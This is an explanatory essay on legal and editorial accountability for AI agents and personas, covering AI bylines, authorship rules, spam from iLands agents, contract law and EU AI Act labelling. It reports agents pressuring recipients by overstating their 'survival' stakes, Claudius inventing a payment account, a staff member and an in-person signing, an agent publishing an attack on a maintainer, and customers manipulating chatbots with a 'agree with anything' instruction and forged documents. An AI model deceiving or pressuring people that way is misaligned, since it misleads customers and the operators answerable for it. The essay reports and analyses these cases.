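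Fast Company Middle East reports that publishers are generally retreating from AI bylines, partly because they worry about search rankings. CoinDesk still marks assisted articles "AI Boost", and ESPN still credits its writing bots. The Cleveland Plain Dealer uses software to turn reporters' raw material into stories, which the reporters are supposed to approve. In September 2026, a journalist accused its sister site Cleveland.com of putting her name on an article from its AI "Express Desk" without her knowledge. Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*, reports that she was on her honeymoon at the time. If her account is right, that byline was worse than Aria Bloom's because it directed complaints to a real person who could not have explained the article and whose reputation would have suffered for any mistakes in it.

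Outside bodies can discipline some of these publishers. IPSO, Britain's largest press regulator, handles complaints against publications, so it can act even when the reporter is invented, but it covers only publishers that have chosen to join. Italy requires professional journalists to belong to an association that can suspend or expel them. Puliafito suggested in April 2025 that the association's regulation of AI might not be enough. One difficulty is that a fictional reporter has no membership to lose, so the association needs to find a member who is responsible for it. The EU's AI Act also relies on publishers, exempting AI-written text from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

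### Why journals refuse AI authors

A few scientific papers listed ChatGPT as an author within weeks of its release in November 2022. In 2023, the two bodies whose guidance most medical journals and many others follow rejected the practice. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. An AI can meet the first two requirements but not the last, because it cannot take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of what it wrote. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) gives the same reason and adds that an AI has no legal standing, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

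These rules were written when chatbots mostly helped with drafting, but agents can now carry out whole research projects. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) reconsiders the question for such agents and reaches the same conclusion, because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Scientists must therefore supervise their agents, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the research afterwards. The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026) similarly asks researchers to keep enough understanding of their own work to justify its claims and explain its methods.

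Journals do not hold every human author to this standard. They print the names of authors who died before publication, and a physics paper with a thousand authors may not have one who could explain all of it. In both cases, other authors can answer for the work or find the colleague who did a particular part, but a paper by an AI alone has no such colleague.

People can benefit from an AI's abilities while remaining responsible for the work. Bjerre cites a 2026 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which an AI second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82% while the clinicians kept responsibility for the decision. But a diagnosis is a small enough task for a doctor to judge the AI's suggestion. A scientist who receives a finished project from an agent may need weeks to understand it well enough to judge it.

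Authorship practice in mathematics has moved away from these rules. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of papers, while OpenAI signs as a company. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for humans. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) describes it as an attempt to stop AI from overpowering people in the field. Neither the declaration nor a journal's authorship rule binds a company that posts a paper on its own site.

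A company's signature gives readers an organisation they can write to or sue, but it does not show which employees understand the proof. Claude's name tells readers more about where the ideas came from, and a human name in its place would be misleading, but Claude's name is not much use to someone with a question. Claude is a series of models, and Anthropic has used at least one unreleased model for mathematics, so a mathematician who asks the public version about a difficult step in that work is questioning a different model. Even the model that did the work would remember nothing of it unless somebody gave it the records.

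Mathematicians can accept an invented author. Since the 1930s, a group of mainly French mathematicians has published textbooks as the fictitious Nicolas Bourbaki. Its members understood the books and could correct the next edition. The Anthropic researchers who read the Claude papers before release are in a similar position.

### Does a machine-checked proof need an author?

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about Hilbert spaces, where a point can have infinitely many coordinates but lengths and angles still make sense. A bounded linear operator is roughly a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every such operator must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that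 has no such subspace, so the answer is no. The proof is five pages long (Antipov 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*).

Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called a kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from the axioms. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt the proof and checked it with three separate kernels. The auditors found no missing steps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

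The auditors also traced the formal theorem's definitions by hand and confirmed that it is about Hilbert spaces. The kernel checks only that a proof is valid, so it would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A plausible wrong theorem existed here, because mathematicians had long known of operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a wider class.

The machine-checked proof gives defenders of AI authorship a good argument. Readers rely on an author's honesty and skill because they cannot check everything themselves. If anyone with a computer can check the proof, the author's character no longer matters, and the theorem would be just as certain if an anonymous stranger had posted the files. The argument succeeds as far as correctness goes. Three proof-checking kernels are more reliable than a tired referee, and outsiders did the one step that needed human judgment, which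 was comparing the formal statement with the real problem.

But authors must give credit as well as vouch for correctness, and Lean keeps no record of where an idea came from. If the construction adapts another mathematician's method without citing it, the proof still passes. A human author can say what she had been reading, but a model trained on much of the published literature may be unable to identify the source of a method. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how researchers used AI. His own essay includes one, in which he says he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples, search for legal precedents and help with the bibliography, but did all the writing himself. Such a statement helps divide credit between a person and a model, but it cannot credit the mathematicians whose work the model learned from.

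A person also has to read complaints and post corrected versions. The Lean proof may be beyond dispute while the accompanying paper, written in ordinary English, misdescribes a step or gets the history wrong. *Go Check Yourself* looked for errata in Anthropic's release four days after it appeared, but such a check is useful only if someone at Anthropic maintains the files.

In 2023 the Swedish mathematician Per Enflo posted a paper that claimed the opposite of Claude's result for Hilbert spaces. Claude's proof implies that Enflo's argument fails somewhere, but it doesn't show where, or whether any of his method survives. Other mathematicians can work this out, as they often do after a human proof, but they would normally expect whoever proved the new result to help.

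The argument from proof checkers hardly applies outside mathematics and some parts of computer science. The ICMJE wrote its rule for medical journals, whose readers need to know whether a trial's patients existed and consented, and whether anyone left out inconvenient results. No program can determine this from the manuscript. An investigator has to ask the people who ran the trial and inspect their records, much as an editor checks a quotation by calling the person quoted.

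## Agents that seek work and sell goods

In late summer 2026, AI agents started emailing journalists and academics to ask for paid work. Many of the emails came from iLands, an agent host that the startup PawLogic launched in July. A user of the iLands app creates an agent with a name and a character, and the agent can then write, make pictures, deal with other agents and look for customers. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and welfare at New York University, got about 40 of these emails in a week, as Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or offered to work for pay.

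The offers were cheap and often odd. Agents emailed Koebler to offer a $20 fact check, descriptions of what an agent saw on street-view maps, and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. An agent called Leo Ashford wrote to the freelance writer Ernie Smith to correct a poem on his website's error page, then offered its services as a researcher. According to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith got more than a dozen such pitches in three days at around $25 each, all from iLands.app addresses.

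Many of these agents said they were AIs, unlike the "Michael Chen" who collected quotations for Acutus. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo prints an email from an agent called Christopher that offered him a market research memo. Christopher disclosed that it was an AI, repeated this below the signature, and wrote that "no is a complete answer". Kgomo still could not tell whether a person had decided to contact him, or who would take responsibility for the exchange if he replied.

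### Why the agents send so many emails

Every iLands agent spends tokens whenever it does anything. These tokens are credits, not the fragments of text that AI companies also call tokens. According to an explanation by PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, reposted by Smith (2026), a thousand tokens pay for about $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends about 230 a day on average, so it can last two to six weeks without income. When its balance reaches zero, it enters "Deep Rest", a dormant state from which more tokens can revive it.

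Cold emailing can pay for itself even if very few recipients buy. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) includes one agent's own price list, in which a short reply costs about ten tokens. If an email costs the same, the agent pays one cent to send it. A $20 sale brings in 20,000 tokens, enough for 2,000 emails or almost three months of average activity. Looking up the recipient costs extra, but even at 100 tokens an email, one sale in 200 attempts would cover the cost. If each of the 200 recipients spends a minute on the email, that one sale takes up more than three hours of their time in total.

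Agents also mention the budget to win work and sales. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) reports that an agent called Yun told Futurism it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and that looking for work was a "survival mechanic". Yun's profile picture looks like a child. The plea exaggerates the danger, since an agent in Deep Rest keeps its memory and can come back, and Tang counted only 173 dormant agents among more than 27,000. He also said that PawLogic was covering much of the computing cost itself. Computing costs money, but PawLogic chose the starting balance, the charges and what happens when the balance reaches zero.

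The network grew quickly. On 23 October 2026, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* counted 77,508 active agents, including 152 that users had brought from elsewhere. It also counted 5,210 agents (about 7%) that had published something, interacted with someone or updated a profile on the social network X at least once. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many emails the agents sent.

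Some agents have found customers. iLands says that a singer called Miya licensed two songs for $100, and that an agent called Kristie Hart won a $105 contract to make a business easier to find locally. Two other agents earned $25 each, one for a history of a railway tunnel and the other for a bassline. A buyer paid $20 for a Dungeons & Dragons adventure priced at $13. These five sales total $275 and are among the successes the company chose to advertise. But Yun's service had no orders in 26 days. Koebler (2026) reports in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* that the creator of Kudzu, an agent outside iLands, spent $147.17 on computing and that Kudzu earned nothing.

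Tang apologised to Sebo on X and said PawLogic's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The company added an unsubscribe option, which Koebler confirmed was working. It also said it was considering limits on how often agents could write and ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

PawLogic gave the agents email addresses, charged them for every action and let them keep writing to strangers, though Tang may well be right that nobody at the company told them to write to Sebo. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) describes scarcity as a natural constraint that makes agents weigh each choice against what they can afford later. A company that builds a system to respond to incentives can expect it to do so, which would be a reasonable basis for blaming PawLogic. Liability under American email law, however, depends on narrower questions.

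### Who sent an agent's email?

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets businesses send commercial email to strangers without permission if they follow certain rules and stop when asked. Canada generally requires consent first, as do EU countries for marketing to individuals.

The Act applies only if an email's main purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. Christopher's offer of a memo clearly qualifies. An email that only asks Sebo what he thinks about AI consciousness does not, and a request for a donation probably doesn't either. Leo Ashford's email began with a correction and ended with an offer. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says in its guide for businesses that a mixed email like this is commercial if a reasonable reader of the subject line or the body would take it for a promotion, and Smith took Ashford's for one. The Act covers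 single emails as well as mass mailings, so it doesn't matter that each agent wrote a separate, tailored message.

The next step is to find who "initiated" the email. The Act, *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (United States Code, 2022), defines initiating a message as originating or transmitting it, or procuring someone else to do so. Several people can initiate the same message, but the agent can't be one of them because it is not a legal person.

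PawLogic is the most obvious candidate because it runs the agents and the emails leave from its domain. An ordinary email provider also transmits its customers' messages, but the Act exempts "routine conveyance", meaning the automatic handling of a message for which "another person" chose the recipients or supplied their addresses. Gmail qualifies when a salesman types in a list of customers. On iLands, the agent often finds the recipients itself. An agent called Carl told Bronsdon it had found him by searching a podcast directory. If no person outside PawLogic chose Bronsdon, the company's claim to the exemption is weaker than it would be if the user had supplied a list of names.

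A user's position depends on what they did. Someone who creates an agent, turns on its email and tells it to find buyers helps originate whatever it sends. A lawyer might argue instead that the user procured the message from PawLogic. The Act defines procuring as intentionally paying or inducing "another person" to send a message on one's behalf, and PawLogic counts as a person, though the agent, being software, does not. The case is much weaker against someone who made a character to chat with and never thought about email. As Kgomo describes it, iLands' documentation makes contact with outsiders subject to permissions and enabled capabilities, so a court would want to know who switched them on.

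Under the Act, an initiator is also the "sender" if the email promotes its own product, service or website. LexisNexis' *Complying with the CAN-SPAM Act* explains that initiators must follow all the rules except some on opting out, which apply only to senders. For iLands, this distinction determines how many agents an opt-out request stops. If Christopher's user is the sender, the request stops only Christopher, and the other 77,507 agents can still write. If PawLogic is the sender, one request should stop them all. PawLogic could argue that the email promoted Christopher's research, and that a line naming iLands does not make it an advertisement for the company. The recipient could answer that PawLogic sells the whole service, including the agent that would do the research. The unsubscribe link avoids the problem because it lets people refuse a single email or everything from iLands.

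Under CAN-SPAM, a commercial email must have accurate routing information and a subject line that does not mislead. It must also identify itself as an advertisement, give the sender's physical postal address, and explain clearly how to opt out. The sender must honor an opt-out request within ten business days. Christopher's disclosures meet few of these requirements. The AI label identifies what wrote the email, which the law does not require, and "no is a complete answer" does not explain how to refuse further emails. The emails sent before PawLogic added an opt-out link carried the most legal risk, unless they offered some other clear way to opt out.

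The FTC lists a maximum penalty of $53,088 for each unlawful email, and OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* leaves that figure in place for this year. Forty unlawful emails to Sebo could therefore cost more than $2.1 million, though a court would be very unlikely to order anything close to that, and some of the emails he received were not commercial. Civil penalties also generally require that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unlawful. PawLogic could claim ignorance about its first few hundred emails, but it could hardly do so for any sent after Tang's apology.

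Recipients can't sue under the Act. The FTC, certain other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet access providers can enforce it. States can claim up to $250 an email, normally capped at $2 million, and a court can triple the damages for deliberate violations or for some ways of collecting addresses. These include automated copying from a website that has promised not to pass its addresses on, so the damages could depend on whether the podcast directory had made that promise.

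No regulator or court is publicly known to have ruled on the iLands emails. Under the Act's wording, PawLogic looks liable for the emails that broke the rules, and a user who set an agent to find customers may be liable too. The FTC already tells businesses that the company whose product an email promotes and the company that sends it may both be responsible, and that a business must still comply with the law when it hires someone else to do its marketing.

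### When software makes the contract

Some recipients said yes. Bronsdon, who hosts a podcast about AI, agreed to pay an agent called Sarah Kelly $5 for an article about what it costs to be an agent. The agent sent him a card payment link and delivered the article after he paid. He asked for edits and then paid another $3 for a longer version. Because he got what he ordered, he never had to find out who the legal seller was.

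American law has long allowed software to form contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms, and a program can also form a contract with a person. An operator therefore can't get out of a sale by saying he didn't know about it.

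E-SIGN, a federal law from 2000, reaches a similar result for commerce between states or with other countries. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. E-SIGN leaves attribution, the hardest part, to other law. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which either side can prove with any evidence. The official comments treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it.

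UETA's drafters had in mind ordering systems that followed fixed rules. In their comments, they also considered programs that might one day learn and act autonomously, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to cover such programs. An iLands agent that picks its own trade and sets its own price is much closer to these programs than to a stock-ordering system.

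The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 that covers such systems. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. The other party cannot rely on an action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and a country may leave articles out.

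The rule for surprises would settle a well-known prank. In December 2023 a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website instructed its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then got it to accept $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe. The dealer didn't hand over the car and nobody sued. The visitor plainly knew that the dealer did not expect to sell a new car for $1, so he could not have relied on the promise. But if a chatbot offered 15% off to a customer who had no reason to doubt it, the dealer would probably have to honour the discount, even if it surprised the management.

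When a program makes a trade, it can be hard to say who knew what. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the trader who had gained from them sued. No person had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. It found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake and held that the contracts were valid. This approach works when a person wrote the program's rules. But an operator who tells an agent to "earn some money" may not have thought about the deal it later makes, so a court would have to look at the operator's instructions and at what the operator did after learning of the deal.

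American courts can also borrow from the law on human agents. The law firm FKKS expects them to ask whether the person who deployed the AI had authorised its conduct. Instructions and permission settings can show express authority. A user who has let the agent do the same kind of thing many times may have given implied authority. If a business puts an agent on its website, customers may reasonably believe the agent speaks for the business, which lawyers call apparent authority. Someone who learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps the money has ratified the deal.

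These rules bind sellers more predictably than buyers. If a shopper sends an agent to buy a lamp, the agent may tick a box accepting terms the shopper never sees. The purchase can still be a contract under UETA, but FKKS considers it unsettled whether the shopper had notice of those terms and consented to them.

### What Moffatt decided

A seller can mislead a buyer even when their contract is valid. The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known ruling on this point for AI. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and the airline later refused the reduction and offered him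 a C$200 coupon.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case in February 2024 under the law of negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot's answers were accurate, and had not shown that it did so. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline argued that he could have checked the policy page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded him C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

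The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also easier than many agent cases will be, because Moffatt knew he was dealing with Air Canada, the airline's name was on the website, and the airline had his money. Without those facts, winning a case over the same false statement would be much less useful to the customer.

### A $20 file with a false description

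A real product from iLands shows how such a dispute might start. An agent called Valdris emailed the games site Rascal to promote *The Wrong Song*, a five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure priced at 2,500 tokens (about $2.50), which it described as "complete, ready-to-run". In *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*, Codega (2026) reports finding no monster statistics, which a game master needs to run a fight, and no list of the magic mushrooms the plot depends on. Codega thinks the user behind Valdris, identified only as "Maltrix", probably told the agent to make something and market it.

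Suppose an agent called Odile Finch sells a similar file for $20, advertised as an adventure with twelve maps and full monster statistics. A buyer in California pays by card and receives five pages with no maps or monster statistics. Odile's operator, a student who is also in California, told the agent to make and sell games and has never looked at the listing.

The student, as Odile's operator, owes the refund. Odile and the buyer made a contract, and under UETA it doesn't matter that the student was unaware of it. The sale was well within the student's instructions, so Odile's authority is not in dispute. The buyer can cancel the contract because a false statement about something important persuaded him to enter it. He doesn't need to prove that anyone lied or was careless, so he is in a better position than someone whom an agent has defamed. He might also succeed in claiming breach of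 warranty, though American courts disagree about whether a download counts as "goods" under the usual sales law. In the EU and Britain, digital content must match its description if the seller is acting as a business, but the student might argue that a hobby is not a business.

California's AB 316 bars the student from defending a claim for harm by saying that the agent invented the maps by itself. That would also be a poor answer to a claim for a refund, because the student has the $20 for maps the buyer does not have. Keeping the money after reading the complaint is also ratification.

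The host might also owe the refund. If its terms or checkout page present it as the seller, the buyer can claim from the host. If it only passes the money on, the buyer would need to show that it took part in the sale in some other way. An agent's balance is only an entry in the host's records, and some person or company holds the actual money, so the statement in PawLogic's press release that the payment "stays with the agent" doesn't settle who owes the refund. A court would ask who can spend the balance, who can cash it out, and who keeps it if the user deletes the agent. FKKS also points to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a California federal court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that a supplier of hiring software had acted as the employers' agent. A host that finds the customers, writes the listing with its own model and takes the payment does more for the seller than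 many human sales agents do.

Suppose the buyer knows only the name Odile Finch. He still has a contract with the student, because people who trade under an invented name are bound by what they agree to. In California, anyone who regularly does business under such a name must file a public statement of who they are, and cannot sue on contracts made in that name until they do. The buyer can sue whether or not the student has filed, but he needs the student's real name and an address for the court papers.

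The buyer would be better off if Odile were human. A human agent who makes a contract without saying whom she represents is normally liable on it herself, so he would have two people to pursue and would already know one of them. Because Odile is an AI persona, he can pursue only the operator, whom he cannot find. Filing a small claim in California costs at least $30, which he would get back only if he won, so he is unlikely to spend weeks tracing the operator to recover $20.

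The buyer should start with whoever took the payment. He can ask the marketplace for a refund and then ask his bank to reverse the charge because the file did not match its description. The federal right to withhold a card payment over poor quality generally applies only to purchases above $50, but the card networks' own rules cover smaller ones. The name on his card statement may also belong to a real company. He has none of these options if he paid in cryptocurrency directly to Odile's wallet. Checks on sellers' identities exist partly for such cases, though how well they work depends on the marketplace.

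### Shops with an AI manager

The buyer has an easier time when a known company backs the agent, as in the small-shop experiments run by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. In Project Vend, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could email Andon Labs to have people restock the shelves for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also secretly posed as the wholesalers.

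Claudius lost money, and the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes. After one customer asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of cubes and sold them below cost. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A customer who did so would have had a good argument that the debt was settled, because the seller's own agent had told them where to pay.

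At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The false claim about the contract did not change anyone's obligations, because the two companies had set up the shop together and any real agreement was between people.

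These results are weak evidence of what agents can do now. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools and fixed procedures for checking costs before quoting a price, and the shop rarely had a losing week. The agents still had a poor grasp of the law. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions at a later date for a price set in advance, and the agents supported the idea until someone mentioned that a 1958 federal law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. If someone had accepted and done the work, the employer would have owed the legal minimum regardless of what the agent had promised.

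Customers can also cheat the agent. When The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried a version of Claudius in late 2025, reporters used forged company documents to persuade it to give its stock away, and the business lost hundreds of dollars. The operator would normally have to honour a discount that the agent gave a customer who merely asked. It could refuse a customer who got the discount with a forged document, since a seller can cancel a contract that a buyer obtained by fraud, whether the buyer deceived a person or software.

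In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, an ordinary shop in San Francisco, with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna chose what to sell and recruited the staff. Andon Labs says it signed a three-year lease on the premises and formally employs the people Luna hired. Luna could not have signed the lease, employed the staff or opened a bank account, so the company has to pay the rent, wages and sales tax even if Luna made every decision that led to them.

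An employee with a missing pay cheque or a customer with a faulty candle can complain to Andon Labs without having to work out what Luna intended. PawLogic could protect its agents' customers in much the same way by agreeing to refund any sale in which an agent on its network misdescribed the goods. Refunds would cost little at $20 a sale, and PawLogic is better placed than any buyer to recover the money from the agent's user.

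## Laws that require AI to identify itself

Many of the iLands agents identified themselves as AIs to the people they emailed. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this kind of notice since 2 August 2026. China has required labels on AI-made content since September 2025, and several American states have narrower laws on bots, chatbots and advertisements.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, so the operator of an agent is usually its deployer. The duties can also apply to a provider or deployer outside the EU if people in the EU see the output.

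### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act binds only providers. They must design any system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, as amended to July 2026, does not mention agents. However, the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to bots on social networks and to agents that can manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or make purchases. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it should build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

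The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Two lawyers at the firm Stibbe point out in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, whereas the guidelines cover agents merely "capable" of it. If an agent built to sort files emailed a stranger, its company could argue that the Act's wording does not cover the agent. That argument would not help PawLogic, which advertises agents that look for customers.

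The notice must reach each person by their first interaction with the system, in a form they will notice. The European Commission gives the example of an agent's email with an AI label at the top. A line in the terms of service, a web address or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. Tessa Marlow's profile, which begins "I am an AI", might not meet this requirement, because someone who gets a reply from Tessa in a long thread sees her name and picture and may never open the profile. An agent must also say what it is when somebody asks.

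Providers need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful member of the likely audience. The guidelines limit this exception to cases with almost no doubt. A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A helpdesk chatbot does not, even though most people know that such chatbots exist. An agent with a human-sounding name, a portrait and a casual writing style would be very unlikely to qualify.

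The duty does not apply when a person properly reviews the AI's reply and sends it as their own. It also does not apply to exchanges between machines that no person sees. It is unclear whether the duty covers Moltbook, because its agents write mainly to one another but anyone can read their posts.

### Marking what the AI produces

Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made, and to make a means of detection available. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Spelling correction and other standard editing need no mark.

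The Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code that explains how to do this. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally calls for two layers of marking in images, audio and video: a digitally signed note in the file's metadata and a watermark that people cannot see or hear. Plain text has no metadata, so it needs only the watermark. To watermark text, a model can slightly favour certain words over equally good ones, in a pattern that a detector can look for. The pattern is harder to find in short passages, and the code exempts very short text. It requires a watermark in anything over 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), but acknowledges that the results may be less reliable than for very long text. The code also lets companies restrict the text detector to verified experts, which would prevent ordinary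 readers from using it.

Source code does not need a watermark. If MJ Rathbun had been active in the EU this December, its 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh would have needed one, but the code it offered to matplotlib would not.

Much of what agents do produces no text or pictures. Before the European Commission published its guidelines, *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argued that the Act probably requires labels on agents' web requests and browser actions, including online payments. Labels would help people distinguish AI activity from human opinion, and metadata could carry them. The Commission's guidelines instead require marks on an agent's written posts but not on its clicks and web requests. This fits the Act's wording better, since a payment is not "audio, image, video or text content". But it means that Article 50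 requires no mark when an agent follows accounts, rates products or votes in online polls.

### Deepfakes and news

The remaining duties apply to deployers. One covers systems that read people's emotions or sort them by physical characteristics, and it is seldom relevant to personas. The other two cover deepfakes and text on matters of public interest, and require a label that people can see or hear without special software.

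The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission includes people who could plausibly exist, among them "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas", which is broader than the common idea of a deepfake as a fake video of a real person, such as a politician. On this reading, a photorealistic portrait of an invented reporter is a deepfake even if it resembles no real person. The interpretation suits the law's purpose, because the portrait still misleads readers, who believe the reporter exists. But it strains the word "existing", and a deployer facing a fine would probably argue this in court.

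If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in the credits. This lighter rule does not cover an invented influencer who demonstrates a sponsored product, because the purpose is to sell.

Text needs a label if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Such matters can include politics, health, consumer safety and scientific developments. A fantasy novel does not need a label. A chatbot's news summary that only one user sees doesn't need one either, because it is not published.

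The label is unnecessary if the text has undergone either human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Many newsrooms will rely on this exemption, but the guidelines make it harder to use than the Act's short wording suggests. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. Automated review, a spelling check or a quick approval does not count, and any substantive AI edit after the sign-off cancels the exemption. The Wire by Acutus used software to draft and review its articles, so it would have needed to label any that it aimed at European readers after 2 August. RuntimeWire could claim the exemption only if its editor checks the facts.

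The code sets out what a label looks like for deployers who sign it. The label's main element is the letters "AI", and the EU offers free icons with "generated" or "modified" beside them. On an article, the label goes near the headline or at the top of the text. In a video, it appears at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. Bontcheva and colleagues report that the added word made the icon clearer and easier to notice in user tests in several EU countries. This finding doesn't show whether such labels change what people believe or buy.

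### Fines and signatories

The fine for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a startup with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office does the rest, mainly where one company provides both the model and the system built on it. Anyone may complain to an authority, but the Act doesn't entitle a deceived reader to damages.

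Signing the code is an easier way for companies to show that they mark and label properly. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Neither PawLogic nor Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models that ran some of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, is on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law, but the marking duty falls on providers of AI systems. A company that releases only a model is not directly bound, so whoever builds an agent on the model must make sure the agent's output is marked.

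### A hobbyist and an agent called Daniel Roux

Suppose Nadia, a nurse in Lyon, installs free software for running AI agents, such as OpenClaw, on her home computer and connects it to a rented model. She names the agent Daniel Roux, gives it a realistic portrait and lets it post about city politics on a social network. Daniel answers anyone who replies. Nadia earns nothing from the account and tells nobody that Daniel is an AI.

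As the person using the agent, Nadia probably has no duties to her readers under Article 50. The Act exempts people from a deployer's duties if they use AI for "purely personal, non-professional activity". The European Commission says this exemption covers someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Nadia would therefore not have to label the portrait or the posts, even if thousands of voters saw them. She would lose the exemption if she regularly earned money from the account or ran it for a political party.

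A court might read the AI Act's exemption more narrowly than the guidelines do. EU data protection law has a similar exemption for personal and household activity. In *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court of Justice held that it did not cover a Swedish churchgoer who had put information about fellow volunteers on a website, because an indefinite number of people could read it. If the court read the AI Act the same way, Daniel's public posts would fall outside the exemption and Nadia would have to label them. Until a court rules, Nadia could reasonably rely on the guidelines.

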